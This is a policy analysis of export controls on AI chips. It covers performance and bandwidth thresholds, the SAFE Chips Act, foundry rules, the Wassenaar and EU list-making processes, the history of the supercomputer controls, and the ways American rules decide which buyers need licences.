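In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, presented at the computer architecture conference ISCA, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) identified which chip features the American rules restrict and then searched through many possible designs that comply. A search of this kind varies features such as the number of processing units, cache size and memory bandwidth, and estimates how fast each combination would run a language model.

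The best designs were 4 per cent faster at prefill and 27 per cent faster at decoding than the baseline, a restricted chip. This fits the arithmetic above. Prefill depends on the operations that TPP counts, so a TPP limit leaves little room to speed it up. Decoding depends mostly on memory bandwidth, which a designer can raise without changing the TPP.

Ning and Wentzlaff also asked how well a set of limits predicts what a chip can do. If chips with the same TPP differ widely in speed, a TPP limit is a poor guide. For example, Nvidia's L20, another chip for China, has a TPP of about 1,900 and a memory bandwidth of 864 GB/s. The H20's TPP is only about a quarter higher, but its memory bandwidth is 4.6 times as high, so it should generate text about 4.6 times as fast for one user at a time.

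When the researchers combined theoretical computing power with limits on a chip's architecture, the spread of performance became up to 42.4 times narrower. That is the best result, not a typical one, and it comes from modelled designs. Real companies would start designing around the combined measures as soon as a government adopted them, just as Nvidia did with the interconnect test. Even so, the size of the gain is a strong argument against relying on TPP alone.

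For gaming chips, Ning and Wentzlaff propose replacing the test of how a company markets a chip with a test of how it is built. Rules could define a gaming design that does graphics well but is inherently limited at AI. They might use memory bandwidth and interconnect speed to do this, since the RTX 4090 has a higher TPP than the A100 but only about half its memory bandwidth, and no fast direct links to other cards. Such rules would need updating, though, because the RTX 5090 already has a memory bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s, twice that of the V100.

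### One measure or several

A bill introduced in December 2025, the U.S. Senate's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025), would write several measures into law. BIS would have to refuse every licence for a listed chip bound for China or another "foreign adversary", or for a company with its headquarters there. The bill keeps the compute and density limits of 3A090, merged into one list, and adds three for bandwidth. A data-centre chip that reaches any one of them is on the list:

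| Measure | Limit in the bill (GB/s) | H20 (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Total DRAM (memory) bandwidth | 4,100 | 4,000 |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 1,100 | 900 |
| Both combined | 5,000 | 4,900 |

The H20 is just below all three thresholds, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Tom's Hardware's *Senators lobby for SAFE Chips Act* also describes the bill as capping sales at the level of the H20 and MI308. The thresholds would stay fixed for 30 months after enactment. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and wtfvote.us's tracking page, *SAFE Chips Act of 2025*, shows no roll-call vote.

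The bill does not define interconnect bandwidth. The H20 also has an ordinary connection to its server's main processor, which carries about 128 GB/s. If that counts, the combined figure is 5,028 GB/s and the H20 is on the list. BIS has settled questions like this before. An older entry for weaker chips counts traffic in both directions over all inputs and outputs, except to memory. A group of states would need an equally precise definition, or two members could read the same datasheet and disagree about whether the chip is controlled.

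Joining limits with "or", as the bill does, makes them harder to design around but also covers more products. A switch chip, which directs traffic in a data centre's network, can easily carry more than 1,100 GB/s while doing very little arithmetic. Whether the bill covers it would depend on what counts as a "digital processing unit". The exclusion for gaming chips would not exempt it, because companies make these switches for data centres.

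A single measure also catches ordinary products. CSET's *A Growing Yard*, a study of more than 900 AI chip products, found 13 Intel Xeon processors that appeared to need at least an expedited licence for China. These are general-purpose server chips that BIS probably never meant to include, but Intel had added circuits for multiplying matrices. Makers of such chips rarely publish the operations per second needed to calculate TPP, so an exporter has to multiply operations per cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed, and choose which of several advertised clock speeds to use. Most of these Xeons have a memory bandwidth of only a few hundred GB/s, so controlling only chips that also exceed a modest bandwidth threshold would take them off the list without removing chips like the H20.

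Designers would also look for ways around a memory limit. The bill counts only DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) notes that Cerebras and Groq have tried filling large chips with SRAM, a faster memory built into the processor's own silicon. SRAM also takes up a lot of area, which lowers a chip's performance density and helps it stay under the existing limits. But these chips hold little data. Groq's first has 230 megabytes of SRAM, so the 70-gigabyte model in the earlier example would need more than 300 such chips.

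The case for counting memory bandwidth is stronger than the case for counting interconnect bandwidth. Memory bandwidth predicts speed on workloads where TPP does not, it appears on nearly every data-centre chip's datasheet, and it rises more slowly than arithmetic speed, so a limit would need revising less often. From the V100 to the H100, memory bandwidth grew less than fourfold while TPP grew about eightfold. Interconnect bandwidth is harder to define, and experience with the H800 suggests that good programmers can make up for much of the performance lost to a slower link. It still deserves some weight in a combined limit, because fast links let a buyer pool the memory bandwidth of several weaker chips.

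## Who writes a control list, and how is it kept up to date?

A limit on total processing performance (TPP) or memory bandwidth has no legal force until a government writes it into a control list. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally does this after consulting the departments of Defense, State and Energy. But BIS said the November 2026 rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council.

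### How an exporter reads an entry

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprints entry 3A090, which has a typical layout. A heading names the goods, and a table gives the reasons for control and the destinations that need a licence. The licence exceptions come below the table, followed by the technical limits and notes on how to measure them.

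Paragraphs within one entry can require licences for very different sets of countries. In the 2025 text, the AI chips in paragraph a needed a licence for every country. The weaker chips in paragraph b needed one for three groups of countries (minus some close partners), and the high-bandwidth memory in paragraph c needed one only for Macau and the arms-embargoed group D:5. The November 2026 rule ended the worldwide requirement. According to Morrison Foerster, chips in paragraph a now need a licence for the three groups and for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but qualifying American-owned buyers in those five countries are exempt.

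Exporters classify their own goods. For example, a server might contain four of Nvidia's L4 data-centre cards, which fall under paragraph a because of their performance density. The server is a computer, so the exporter looks in category 4, where entry 4A090 covers computers that contain such chips. A server that matched nothing on the list would fall into a residual class called EAR99, and most buyers could receive it without a licence. An exporter who is unsure can ask BIS for a ruling.

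Small errors in an entry can reverse its meaning. In January 2025, BIS published a table that applied one of the controls to "the entire entry, except 3A090.a", although another part of the regulations required a licence worldwide for those chips. BIS corrected the table 26 days later.

### The foundry presumption

Self-classification works badly when the company that ships a chip did not design it. In 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC had reportedly been filling orders from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that denied any link to Huawei.

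BIS responded in January 2025 by reversing the burden of proof. The rule covers logic chips made with a 16/14-nanometre process or a more advanced one, or with non-planar transistors. When a foundry or a packaging company exports such a chip, it must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. BIS gives three ways to overcome the presumption:

1. A designer that BIS has approved or authorised states the chip's TPP and performance density, and both are outside the limits.
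2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. A packaging company on a BIS list does the packaging and makes the same statement.

Foundries can estimate a chip's transistor count without understanding its design by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. This tends to overstate the total, so in close cases they may count from the design file instead.

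The transistor count only roughly tracks the real limits. An H100 has about 98 million transistors per square millimetre, so 30 billion would fill about 306 square millimetres. At the H100's performance density of 19.4, a die of that size would have a TPP of about 5,900, well over the main limit. A chip just large enough to reach the second limit, a TPP of 1,600, would need only about 8 billion transistors. Chips that reach a limit with fewer than 30 billion transistors would still legally be on the list, but the foundry would have no duty to presume so. BIS can't simply lower the count to 8 billion, because that would also cover phone processors such as the one in Apple's iPhone 15 Pro, which has 19 billion.

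In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the test by location instead. It removed the second and third routes for certain designers because it wanted oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, describes the scheme the change is meant to stop. Chinese investors set up a front company in South-East Asia, keep each chip's transistor count below the limit, and order the chips from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry.

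Designers can no longer use the two routes if they are located in the three restricted country groups or the five newly added countries, or have an ultimate parent there. Small design firms without approved status had relied on these routes. 이 also expects harm to the packaging industry, since six of the 24 companies on the BIS list are Korean, among them Samsung and Doosan Tesna. A start-up in Singapore that designs a modest networking chip at 14 nanometres must now obtain approval, or its foundry must treat the chip as an AI accelerator. That is a heavy burden, but checking who is behind each design firm is probably the only way to close the loophole while the transistor-count test stays so loose.

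Designers based in Taiwan or certain partner countries provisionally count as "authorised" if they let the foundry report information about them to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). They originally had until 13 April 2026 to apply for full approval, but BIS moved the deadline to 31 December 2026. After that date, an applicant keeps the provisional status for only 180 days.

### How the Wassenaar list works

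Many entries on national lists come from international regimes. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) lists four whose decisions help determine the EU's list. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological weapons, each cover a narrow field. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and general dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses, which include electronics and computers. According to Molnár's *General Debate Statement* (2026), 33 states founded it thirty years ago. It now has 42 members, including the United States, Japan, South Korea, most EU countries, India, Ukraine and Russia.

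A new entry on the Wassenaar control list starts as a proposal from a member, with technical reasons and draft wording. Specialists from the member governments discuss it in an Experts Group, usually over two rounds of meetings in a year, and often rewrite the limits. The proposal then goes to the plenary held in Vienna each December. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* notes that members decide by consensus, so a single objection blocks it. If nobody objects, each member writes the entry into its own law on its own timetable.

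Members also tell each other about sales they have refused. Under the Arrangement's founding document, the 1996 *Initial Elements*, they report refusals for ordinary dual-use goods in aggregate twice a year, and refusals for goods on a "sensitive" list individually within 60 days. A member may approve a sensitive sale even if another member refused essentially the same one in the previous three years, but it must report the approval. CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* calls the system voluntary and notes that members have no tools to make each other comply.

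The Wassenaar Arrangement held its latest plenary on 3 and 4 December 2025. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, among others, and removed certain temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. The statement mentions no agreement on AI chips. The next plenary is due in Vienna in December 2026.

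Wassenaar has no entry based on TPP. It covers some programmable chips, and it covers whole computers by a measure called adjusted peak performance. This takes the speed at 64 bits, in trillions of operations per second, and multiplies it by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, or by 0.3 for others. The limit is 70. A server with eight H100s exceeds it even at the lower weight:

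0.3 × 8 × 67 ≈ 161.

Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra has almost four times the H100's TPP, but Nvidia cut its 64-bit speed to about 1.25 trillion operations per second. Eight of them score only

0.9 × 8 × 1.25 = 9.

The measure, like the American definition of a supercomputer, suits scientific simulation much better than AI. Replacing 64-bit arithmetic units with 4-bit ones makes a chip better for AI but lowers its score.

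### Russia's veto and the lists outside Wassenaar

Russia has had a veto over new Wassenaar entries since 1996, but its invasion of Ukraine in 2022 turned the veto into a serious obstacle. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that Russia again blocked several additions in 2025, though small updates still went through. A growing number of states, and the EU, have responded by adopting the blocked controls themselves. They use text that experts had already discussed at Wassenaar, so much of the drafting still happens there even when the members cannot adopt the result.

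In September 2024 the United States added controls on quantum computers, advanced chipmaking equipment and other items, and created a licence exception for countries that had adopted equivalent controls. The exception gives other governments a reason to copy the American entries exactly, because their companies can then receive the goods without an American licence.

EU governments agreed that the European Commission could amend the common control list, but only to match what member states have accepted in the international regimes. Article 17(1) of the Dual-Use Regulation, quoted in European Commission (2025), refers to "obligations and commitments". The word "commitments" lets the Commission act when the regimes fail to reach consensus, provided that the EU's members have individually committed to the control. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* describes the resulting "500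 series" of entries. The first, in 2025, covered quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips, such as programmable ones.

The wording suggests that the series first covered AI accelerators a year later. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the Commission's update of 14 September added chips with "one or more digital processing units". The American entry 3A090 opens with the same phrase. According to AEB, the update expanded entry 3A501 and took effect on 20 November 2026, the day after publication.

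A single EU country can also control an item before the EU does. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that members notify the Commission of the items on their own lists, and any other member may then require a licence for them. Britain amends its list separately. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) sets out its latest proposed changes, from October 2026.

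The main weakness of these parallel lists is their membership. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel are all important to the chip industry, but none belongs to Wassenaar, as CSIS notes. A new chip regime would have to bring in some of them and leave out Russia.

### The supercomputer controls

Governments have tried to limit exports of computing power before. From 1949 to March 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their exports to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal body in Paris. By the end, its 17 members were Japan, Australia and most of NATO. Unlike Wassenaar, CoCom let any member block another's sale of a listed good to a target country. Members accepted this because they agreed on who the adversary was, but that agreement ended with the Soviet Union.

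The measure of a powerful computer changed three times:

| Used from | Measure | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | Processing data rate | Millions of bits processed per second |
| 1991 | Composite theoretical performance | Millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), adjusted for bit length |
| 2006 | Adjusted peak performance | Trillions of 64-bit operations per second, weighted by type of processor |
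| 2022 | TPP (for chips) | Trillions of operations per second times bit length |

The second measure resembled TPP but gave more weight to operations on short numbers. It counted a 16-bit operation as half of a 64-bit one, while TPP counts it as a quarter.

The limits themselves moved much faster. From 1996, the main American limits applied to a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. Reports by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditor that works for the US Congress, trace the changes:

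| Announced or in force | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| Before 1994 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

(The first two figures are the general threshold for a supercomputer. Military buyers had a lower limit, 2,000 MTOPS, in 1996.) Between January 1996 and January 2002 the limit rose 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months.

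The 1996 figure came largely from a Stanford study, *Building on the Basics* (1995), by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart. They asked whether any defensible limit still existed. Such a limit had to be above the performance of machines that governments could no longer control, either because manufacturers sold them in large numbers through resellers or because buyers could easily move or upgrade them. It also had to be below the performance that important military applications needed.

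The study put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in 1995 and projected about 7,000 by 1997. Many military problems already needed less computing power than this, since engineers had designed earlier weapons on much weaker machines. Enough applications still needed more to justify a limit for a few more years, but the researchers doubted that this would last. The Clinton administration set the civilian limit at 7,000, roughly the lower bound the study projected for a year later.

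In *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998), the GAO found that the study lacked empirical evidence for its claim that such computers were uncontrollable, and had not assessed how countries of concern could use them for military purposes. Market developments soon supported the claim that the computers were uncontrollable, but the criticism about military uses seems fair, because without that assessment the upper bound is a guess.

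Congress slowed the updates with a law passed in 1997, after American computers had reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories. The law required exporters to notify the government before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the 50 or so countries. To raise that threshold, the president had to report to Congress and wait 180 days. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, exceeded the threshold. The White House had announced a higher one in July, but it could not take effect until the following January.

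By December 2000 the GAO considered the whole control system ineffective, because buyers could link many uncontrolled machines into a cluster and MTOPS was no longer a valid measure of a computer's performance. In *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High-Performance Computer Controls* (2002), it criticised the increase in the threshold to 190,000 MTOPS. It said the president's report focused on how available the computers were and said too little about how countries of concern would use the newly decontrolled machines, some of which those countries had struggled to build themselves.

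The Stanford test is hard to apply to AI chips. The lower bound is already high, since ordinary shops sell gaming cards with a TPP just under 4,800 and Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of roughly 12,500. There is barely an upper bound for a single chip, because a buyer can combine many of them. A 1990s weapons designer might have needed only one machine, but a developer of leading AI models needs tens of thousands of chips. A limit that is too low to keep out any particular chip can therefore still keep out most of the quantity, as long as the rival's own factories cannot supply it.

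### How quickly limits age

Improvements in hardware and algorithms gradually make a limit on computing power outdated. Better hardware raises the lower bound, which a regulator can track in product catalogues. Better algorithms lower the upper bound because developers need less computing to get the same capability.

Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a task that needed 10²⁶ operations at the start needs this many after two years:

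10²⁶ ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴.

A buyer with 100,000 chips just below the density limits, each with a TPP of almost 2,400, would have needed a little over six months for the original run. Two years later, with the chip limit unchanged, the buyer could get the same result in between five and six days, or in six months with fewer than 2,800 chips.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic is one of the three leading American developers, and most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The January 2025 control on model parameters applied only above that threshold. If BIS had kept it, the control would have missed most of those models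 less than two years after it was published.

Lowering the chip limit to compensate is impractical because BIS would soon be licensing office computers. A sixfold cut each year would take the main limit from 4,800 to 133 in two years. Microsoft requires 40 trillion operations per second from the AI processor in its Copilot+ laptops, which at 8 bits is a TPP of 320, more than twice that limit.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the control. If the aim is to keep a particular capability out of reach, such as a model that can help design a weapon, a fixed limit only delays it. If the aim is to stay ahead of a rival, the ratio of the two sides' computing power matters, because better algorithms help both. With algorithms improving sixfold a year, a country with a tenth of the computing power reaches a given capability about 15 months later, assuming its algorithms are equally good.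 The delay could be longer, because a country short of computing power will probably find fewer improvements itself. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### Ways to update a list

Wassenaar leaves updates to a panel of experts whose governments must all agree. The experts draft well, but the cycle is slow. An entry agreed in December 2025 became EU law on 20 November 2026, and the discussion before the plenary can easily take another year. Efficiency can increase 36-fold in those roughly two years.

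A scheduled review at least forces governments to re-examine their limits, but it works badly if the schedule also forbids them to act sooner. The proposed SAFE Chips Act would freeze its limits for 30 months, during which algorithms would become about 88 times as efficient at the estimated rate. The supercomputer controls suggest that waiting periods can also do harm by keeping restrictions on products that anyone can buy.

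An automatic index would avoid the negotiations. Governments could, for example, set the limit at a quarter of the TPP of the best chip on the market. The foundry rule has a simpler version, a timetable that raises the permitted transistor count for chips without high-bandwidth memory, but the timetable omits 2028. BIS's text allows 35 billion transistors for exports "completed in 2027" and 40 billion for those in 2029 or later. Read literally, the text returns the limit to 30 billion for 2028.

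An index also depends on the measure it tracks. With Blackwell Ultra, an index based on the highest score would have risen by half only because Nvidia added faster 4-bit arithmetic. Any index that rises with the best chip loosens the control while better algorithms are making each chip more useful. It would suit a policy of keeping a rival a fixed distance behind, but would be a poor way to keep a dangerous capability out of reach.

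Delegated powers are the fastest way to update a control list. BIS can change an entry without prior notice or public comment, as it did with the correction of February 2025. This makes the rules less stable, since companies cannot plan for a sudden rule the way they can for a published schedule. In the EU, the Council and the European Parliament have two months to object after the Commission adopts a change, which becomes law if neither objects. The 2026 update took nine weeks from announcement to publication.

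For a group of states, the EU's procedure is a better model than Wassenaar's. The members could let a technical panel adjust the numerical limits within agreed bounds, and each change would take effect unless a majority objected within two months. One member could then no longer block an update by doing nothing. Governments would still have to decide whether to add a new kind of limit, such as one on memory bandwidth, because that changes which companies lose sales.

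## How are buyers sorted into those who may and may not buy?

Whether a seller needs a licence to ship a listed chip depends on the buyer. American rules can require one because of where the buyer is located, where its parent company has its headquarters, or because the rules name the buyer specifically. Vetting the buyer in advance can remove the need for a licence.

### The buyer's location

BIS puts countries into lettered groups. Group A contains partner countries. Those in column A:5 can receive the widest range of goods without individual licences, and those in A:6 have fewer privileges. Group D contains countries that concern the US government: D:1 for national security, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for arms embargoes. Exporting AI chips to a country in D:1, D:4 or D:5 requires a licence, unless the country is also in A:5 or A:6.

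These groups were not designed for AI chips, and countries enter and leave them for unrelated reasons. Cambodia left D:5 in February 2026 because the State Department had removed it from the list of arms-embargoed countries three months earlier (BIS, 2026). The United Arab Emirates (UAE) needed a licence for AI chips because it was in D:4, a group that concerns missiles. In July 2026 BIS moved the country to A:5 (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). That alone would have freed every Emirati buyer from the licence requirement, so BIS wrote a separate chip requirement for the UAE and exempted the government and a list of named companies from it.

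In November the Bureau of Industry and Security bypassed the groups again. It added Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries individually because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the commerce secretary can add more. (The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted the whole world into three tiers instead.)

A buyer's address is easy to check, but a location test treats every buyer in a country alike. A hospital in Singapore now needs a licence for an H100. If location were the only test, a Chinese company could get H100s for a data centre in Mexico without a licence.

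### The parent company's headquarters

Under the headquarters test, sellers have needed a licence since 17 November 2023 to send AI chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. This applies wherever the buyer operates, even if the chips are going to a data centre in Mexico. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the chain of ownership. If a Beijing company owns a Singapore company that owns a buyer in Dubai, the seller needs a licence to supply the Dubai buyer.

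For a year, many sellers were unsure whether the test still applied. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved it, for the most powerful chips, into a new worldwide licence requirement. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the new requirements, but left unclear whether the older test survived. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) added to the confusion by deciding that this announcement was itself a "rule", which could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, expected the decision to have little practical effect because the GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything. On 31 May BIS confirmed that the test had applied all along.

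*The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that Chinese companies may have bought hundreds of thousands of chips in the meantime. The evidence for that number is thin because it comes from one anonymous person in the chip supply chain who spoke to Reuters. Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it because the Commerce Department had already sent it a letter stating the requirement. But server makers and distributors without such a letter could still have believed that the test had lapsed, and this ambiguity is well documented.

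The guidance also let "bona fide" data-centre operators keep using chips they already had, until further notice. Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that it did not define the term.

The test's main weakness is that a company can rearrange its headquarters and parents on paper. *Chinese firms tap Singapore-Malaysia model to shed 'Made in China' label* (Shu, 2026) reports that more and more Chinese technology companies are setting up corporate entities in Singapore and factories in Malaysia to weaken their association with China. An American parent is even more useful. *For Compliance Teams* (Kenyon, 2026) describes a CBS News report that Nvidia sells its most advanced chips to companies that are American-owned on paper but controlled by Chinese entities. The November rule probably makes this disguise more attractive, because it exempts sales to American-owned buyers as long as the seller reports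 them.

### The Entity List

The Entity List names organisations. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury can add one by majority vote if "specific and articulable facts" suggest that it is acting, or may act, against American security or foreign policy. Sellers need a licence to supply most listed organisations with anything that American rules cover, including ordinary office computers. BIS added 140 names in one day in December 2024 (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*).

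The list has less effect on sales of AI chips to China, which need a licence anyway, than on sales of other goods, such as factory equipment, or sales to buyers in countries where the location and headquarters tests don't apply.

A listing covers only the legal entity it names, so a listed company can also buy through a subsidiary with a different name. BIS tried to close this gap with the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which extended the restrictions to any company in which one or more listed organisations hold, directly or indirectly, a combined stake of at least 50 per cent (BIS (2025)). If one listed company owns 30 per cent of a buyer and another owns 25 per cent, the rule covers the buyer. Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) traces the rule to the US Treasury's rule for financial sanctions.

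The rule also works its way down a chain of companies. Suppose a listed company owns half of company B, and B owns half of company C. The listed company's share of C is only

0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent,

but the rule covers C, because it covers B and B owns half of C. If the listed company owned 49 per cent of B and B owned all of C, its share of C would be 49 per cent and the rule would cover neither. Any fixed percentage produces results like this, and corporate lawyers know how to stay on the right side of it.

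The Affiliates Rule is not in force. BIS suspended it for all countries on 10 November 2025, about six weeks after it took effect, as part of a trade truce. In exchange, China suspended its new controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027. China likewise extended its suspension of export restrictions on 16 American entities by two months (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026)).

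### Vetting in advance

A validated end user is a buyer that officials have examined beforehand. The programme began in 2007 with buyers in China and India, and BIS extended it to data centres in October 2024. Approved data centres could receive chips under one general authorisation instead of many individual licences, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* describes. Data centres in arms-embargoed countries could not apply. The others had to:

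- disclose their owners and any ties to governments or armed forces
- identify current and prospective customers
- show how they controlled access to the building and the computers
- describe their network equipment and suppliers
- run an export compliance programme, keep records and report to BIS
- let American officials inspect the site

Officials also considered how well the host country enforced its own export controls.

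This is the only one of the four methods that assesses how a buyer behaves. It is expensive, though, and suits a large cloud company far better than a hospital with eight chips. Approvals also go out of date as a buyer's customers and owners change, so officials have to be willing to withdraw them. In December 2024 BIS removed three companies from the wider programme. The AI Diffusion Rule revised the data-centre version a month later, but the revision lapsed with that rule.

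The UAE list of July 2026, a newer form of vetting, lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, receive AI chips without a licence. It also approves two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42, and eight American ones: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Other companies can apply, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The approvals of G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply like other companies.

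The Federal Register text is much vaguer than the 2024 programme about what an applicant must show. It mentions a case-by-case assessment of American interests, including the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record", but sets no security standards for data centres. The agreement between the two governments may contain such standards, but a rival applicant has no way to compare itself with G42.

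### What a seller has to find out

All of these methods rely heavily on sellers to investigate their customers, a duty known as "know your customer". The seller of an AI chip has to establish who will finally use it, where, and for what, and check the names of everyone involved against the lists. It also has to trace the buyer's ownership up to the ultimate parent. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* advises sellers to do this before shipment, and Crowell & Moring also recommend identifying the people who ultimately own the company. The November rule goes further, directing chip exporters, foundries and data centres to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control from a D:5 country or Macau.

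Many of the rules apply only if the seller has "knowledge", which American regulations define as being sure of a fact or aware that it is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness if a seller consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them, for example by never asking who owns a customer because it suspects the answer.

BIS also publishes "red flags", warning signs that oblige a seller to ask more questions. One of the oldest examples is an order for sophisticated computers from a small bakery. If there are no red flags, the seller can generally rely on what the customer says. BIS added eight more red flags in December 2024, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The suspended Affiliates Rule contained a particularly strict one, Red Flag 29, which required a seller to get a licence if it knew a customer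 had a listed owner but could not determine the owner's percentage stake (International Trade Insights (2025)). The buyer therefore had to prove the percentage or wait for a licence, so an unclear ownership structure no longer gave it an advantage.

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed similar checks for cloud companies, modelled on banks' checks of their customers. Cloud providers would identify customers who rented enough computing power to train the most advanced models, keep records on them and report them to the government. Officials could then stop a particular customer without banning a whole country. At the time, BIS did not treat renting computing power as an export, a position it had taken in 2009 and repeated in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access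 to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Parts of the idea soon reached policy. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report large training runs. A year later, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. Customer checks have since returned through export controls. Under the January 2026 policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires Chinese buyers of H200s to screen their remote users. The November 2026 rule requires data centres abroad to investigate their cloud customers.

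### Hard cases

A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary is easy to classify. It fails the headquarters test and, since November, the location test too. A company that Chinese founders have moved to Singapore, with no parent left in China, is much harder. It now fails the location test in Singapore, but if it builds its data centre in Mexico, its eligibility depends on whether its real headquarters is still in Shenzhen. To determine that, officials would need to know where its senior managers work and who can dismiss them, because a registration certificate isn't enough.

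A Portuguese data-centre company owned by a Luxembourg investment fund would pass the location and headquarters tests even if 40 per cent of the fund's money came from China. The Affiliates Rule would not cover the company even if every Chinese investor were on the Entity List, because a 40 per cent stake is too small. Under the November rule the seller has to look into the Chinese stake, but the headquarters and the ultimate parent still determine whether the company needs a licence. This is reasonable if the investors are passive, but it is a mistake if one of them appoints the directors or has lent the company the money for its chips, since either can give an investor with 10 per cent more influence than a passive investor with 40 per cent.

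A university can run cancer research and weapons research on the same cluster, and its address and parent organisation don't show whether it does. A blacklist can name a single laboratory, but the laboratory's staff may be able to use another department's computers. Vetting works better here because it can cover who has access to the machines. The UAE list treats universities oddly. The Emirati armed forces can receive AI chips without a licence, but a university with a research grant from them is not covered by that approval, because the approval excludes contractors and grantees of government agencies.

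Resellers are a problem for every method because it is hard to infer who their customers are from their own location and ownership. The UAE list sensibly requires approval of the final recipient and all end users, rather than of intermediaries. This works when the reseller already has an order. If it buys chips for stock, there is no end user to check yet, and the reseller must do the checking when it sells them. A stricter rule would allow shipments only when the end user is named, but deliveries would be slower and small customers would have less choice.

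A company can also change hands after delivery. Suppose a Malaysian company lawfully receives 500 H100s, and a Chinese company buys the Malaysian company a year later. The chips have not moved, and the same Malaysian company still owns them. The original seller is not at fault unless it knew of the plan. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule applies to later changes of use, even by someone who had no part in the original sale, but that control on data centres starts at the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Below that level, whether the takeover is restricted depends on whether a new parent makes the company a new end user, which lawyers could argue either way. A clearer approach would be a licence condition requiring the owner to report any change of control and, if the new parent would not have qualified to buy the chips, to sell them to someone who does.

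### What a shared classification would need

If several governments ran these tests together, they would need common definitions of headquarters, parent and control so that officials in different countries reached the same answer about the same company. EU anti-money-laundering rules already require companies to identify people who own more than 25 per cent of them, so a 25 per cent threshold for closer examination would let officials use information that companies already collect. Exceeding the threshold should lead to questions rather than automatic refusal, which would stop many harmless buyers such as the Portuguese company.

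Taiwan put Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC on its own list in June 2025, so parallel blacklists are possible. Evidence is harder to share than definitions because much of it comes from intelligence agencies, which rarely give allies everything they have. A workable minimum would be to share an unclassified summary for each listed entity, along with any ownership records and licence refusals.

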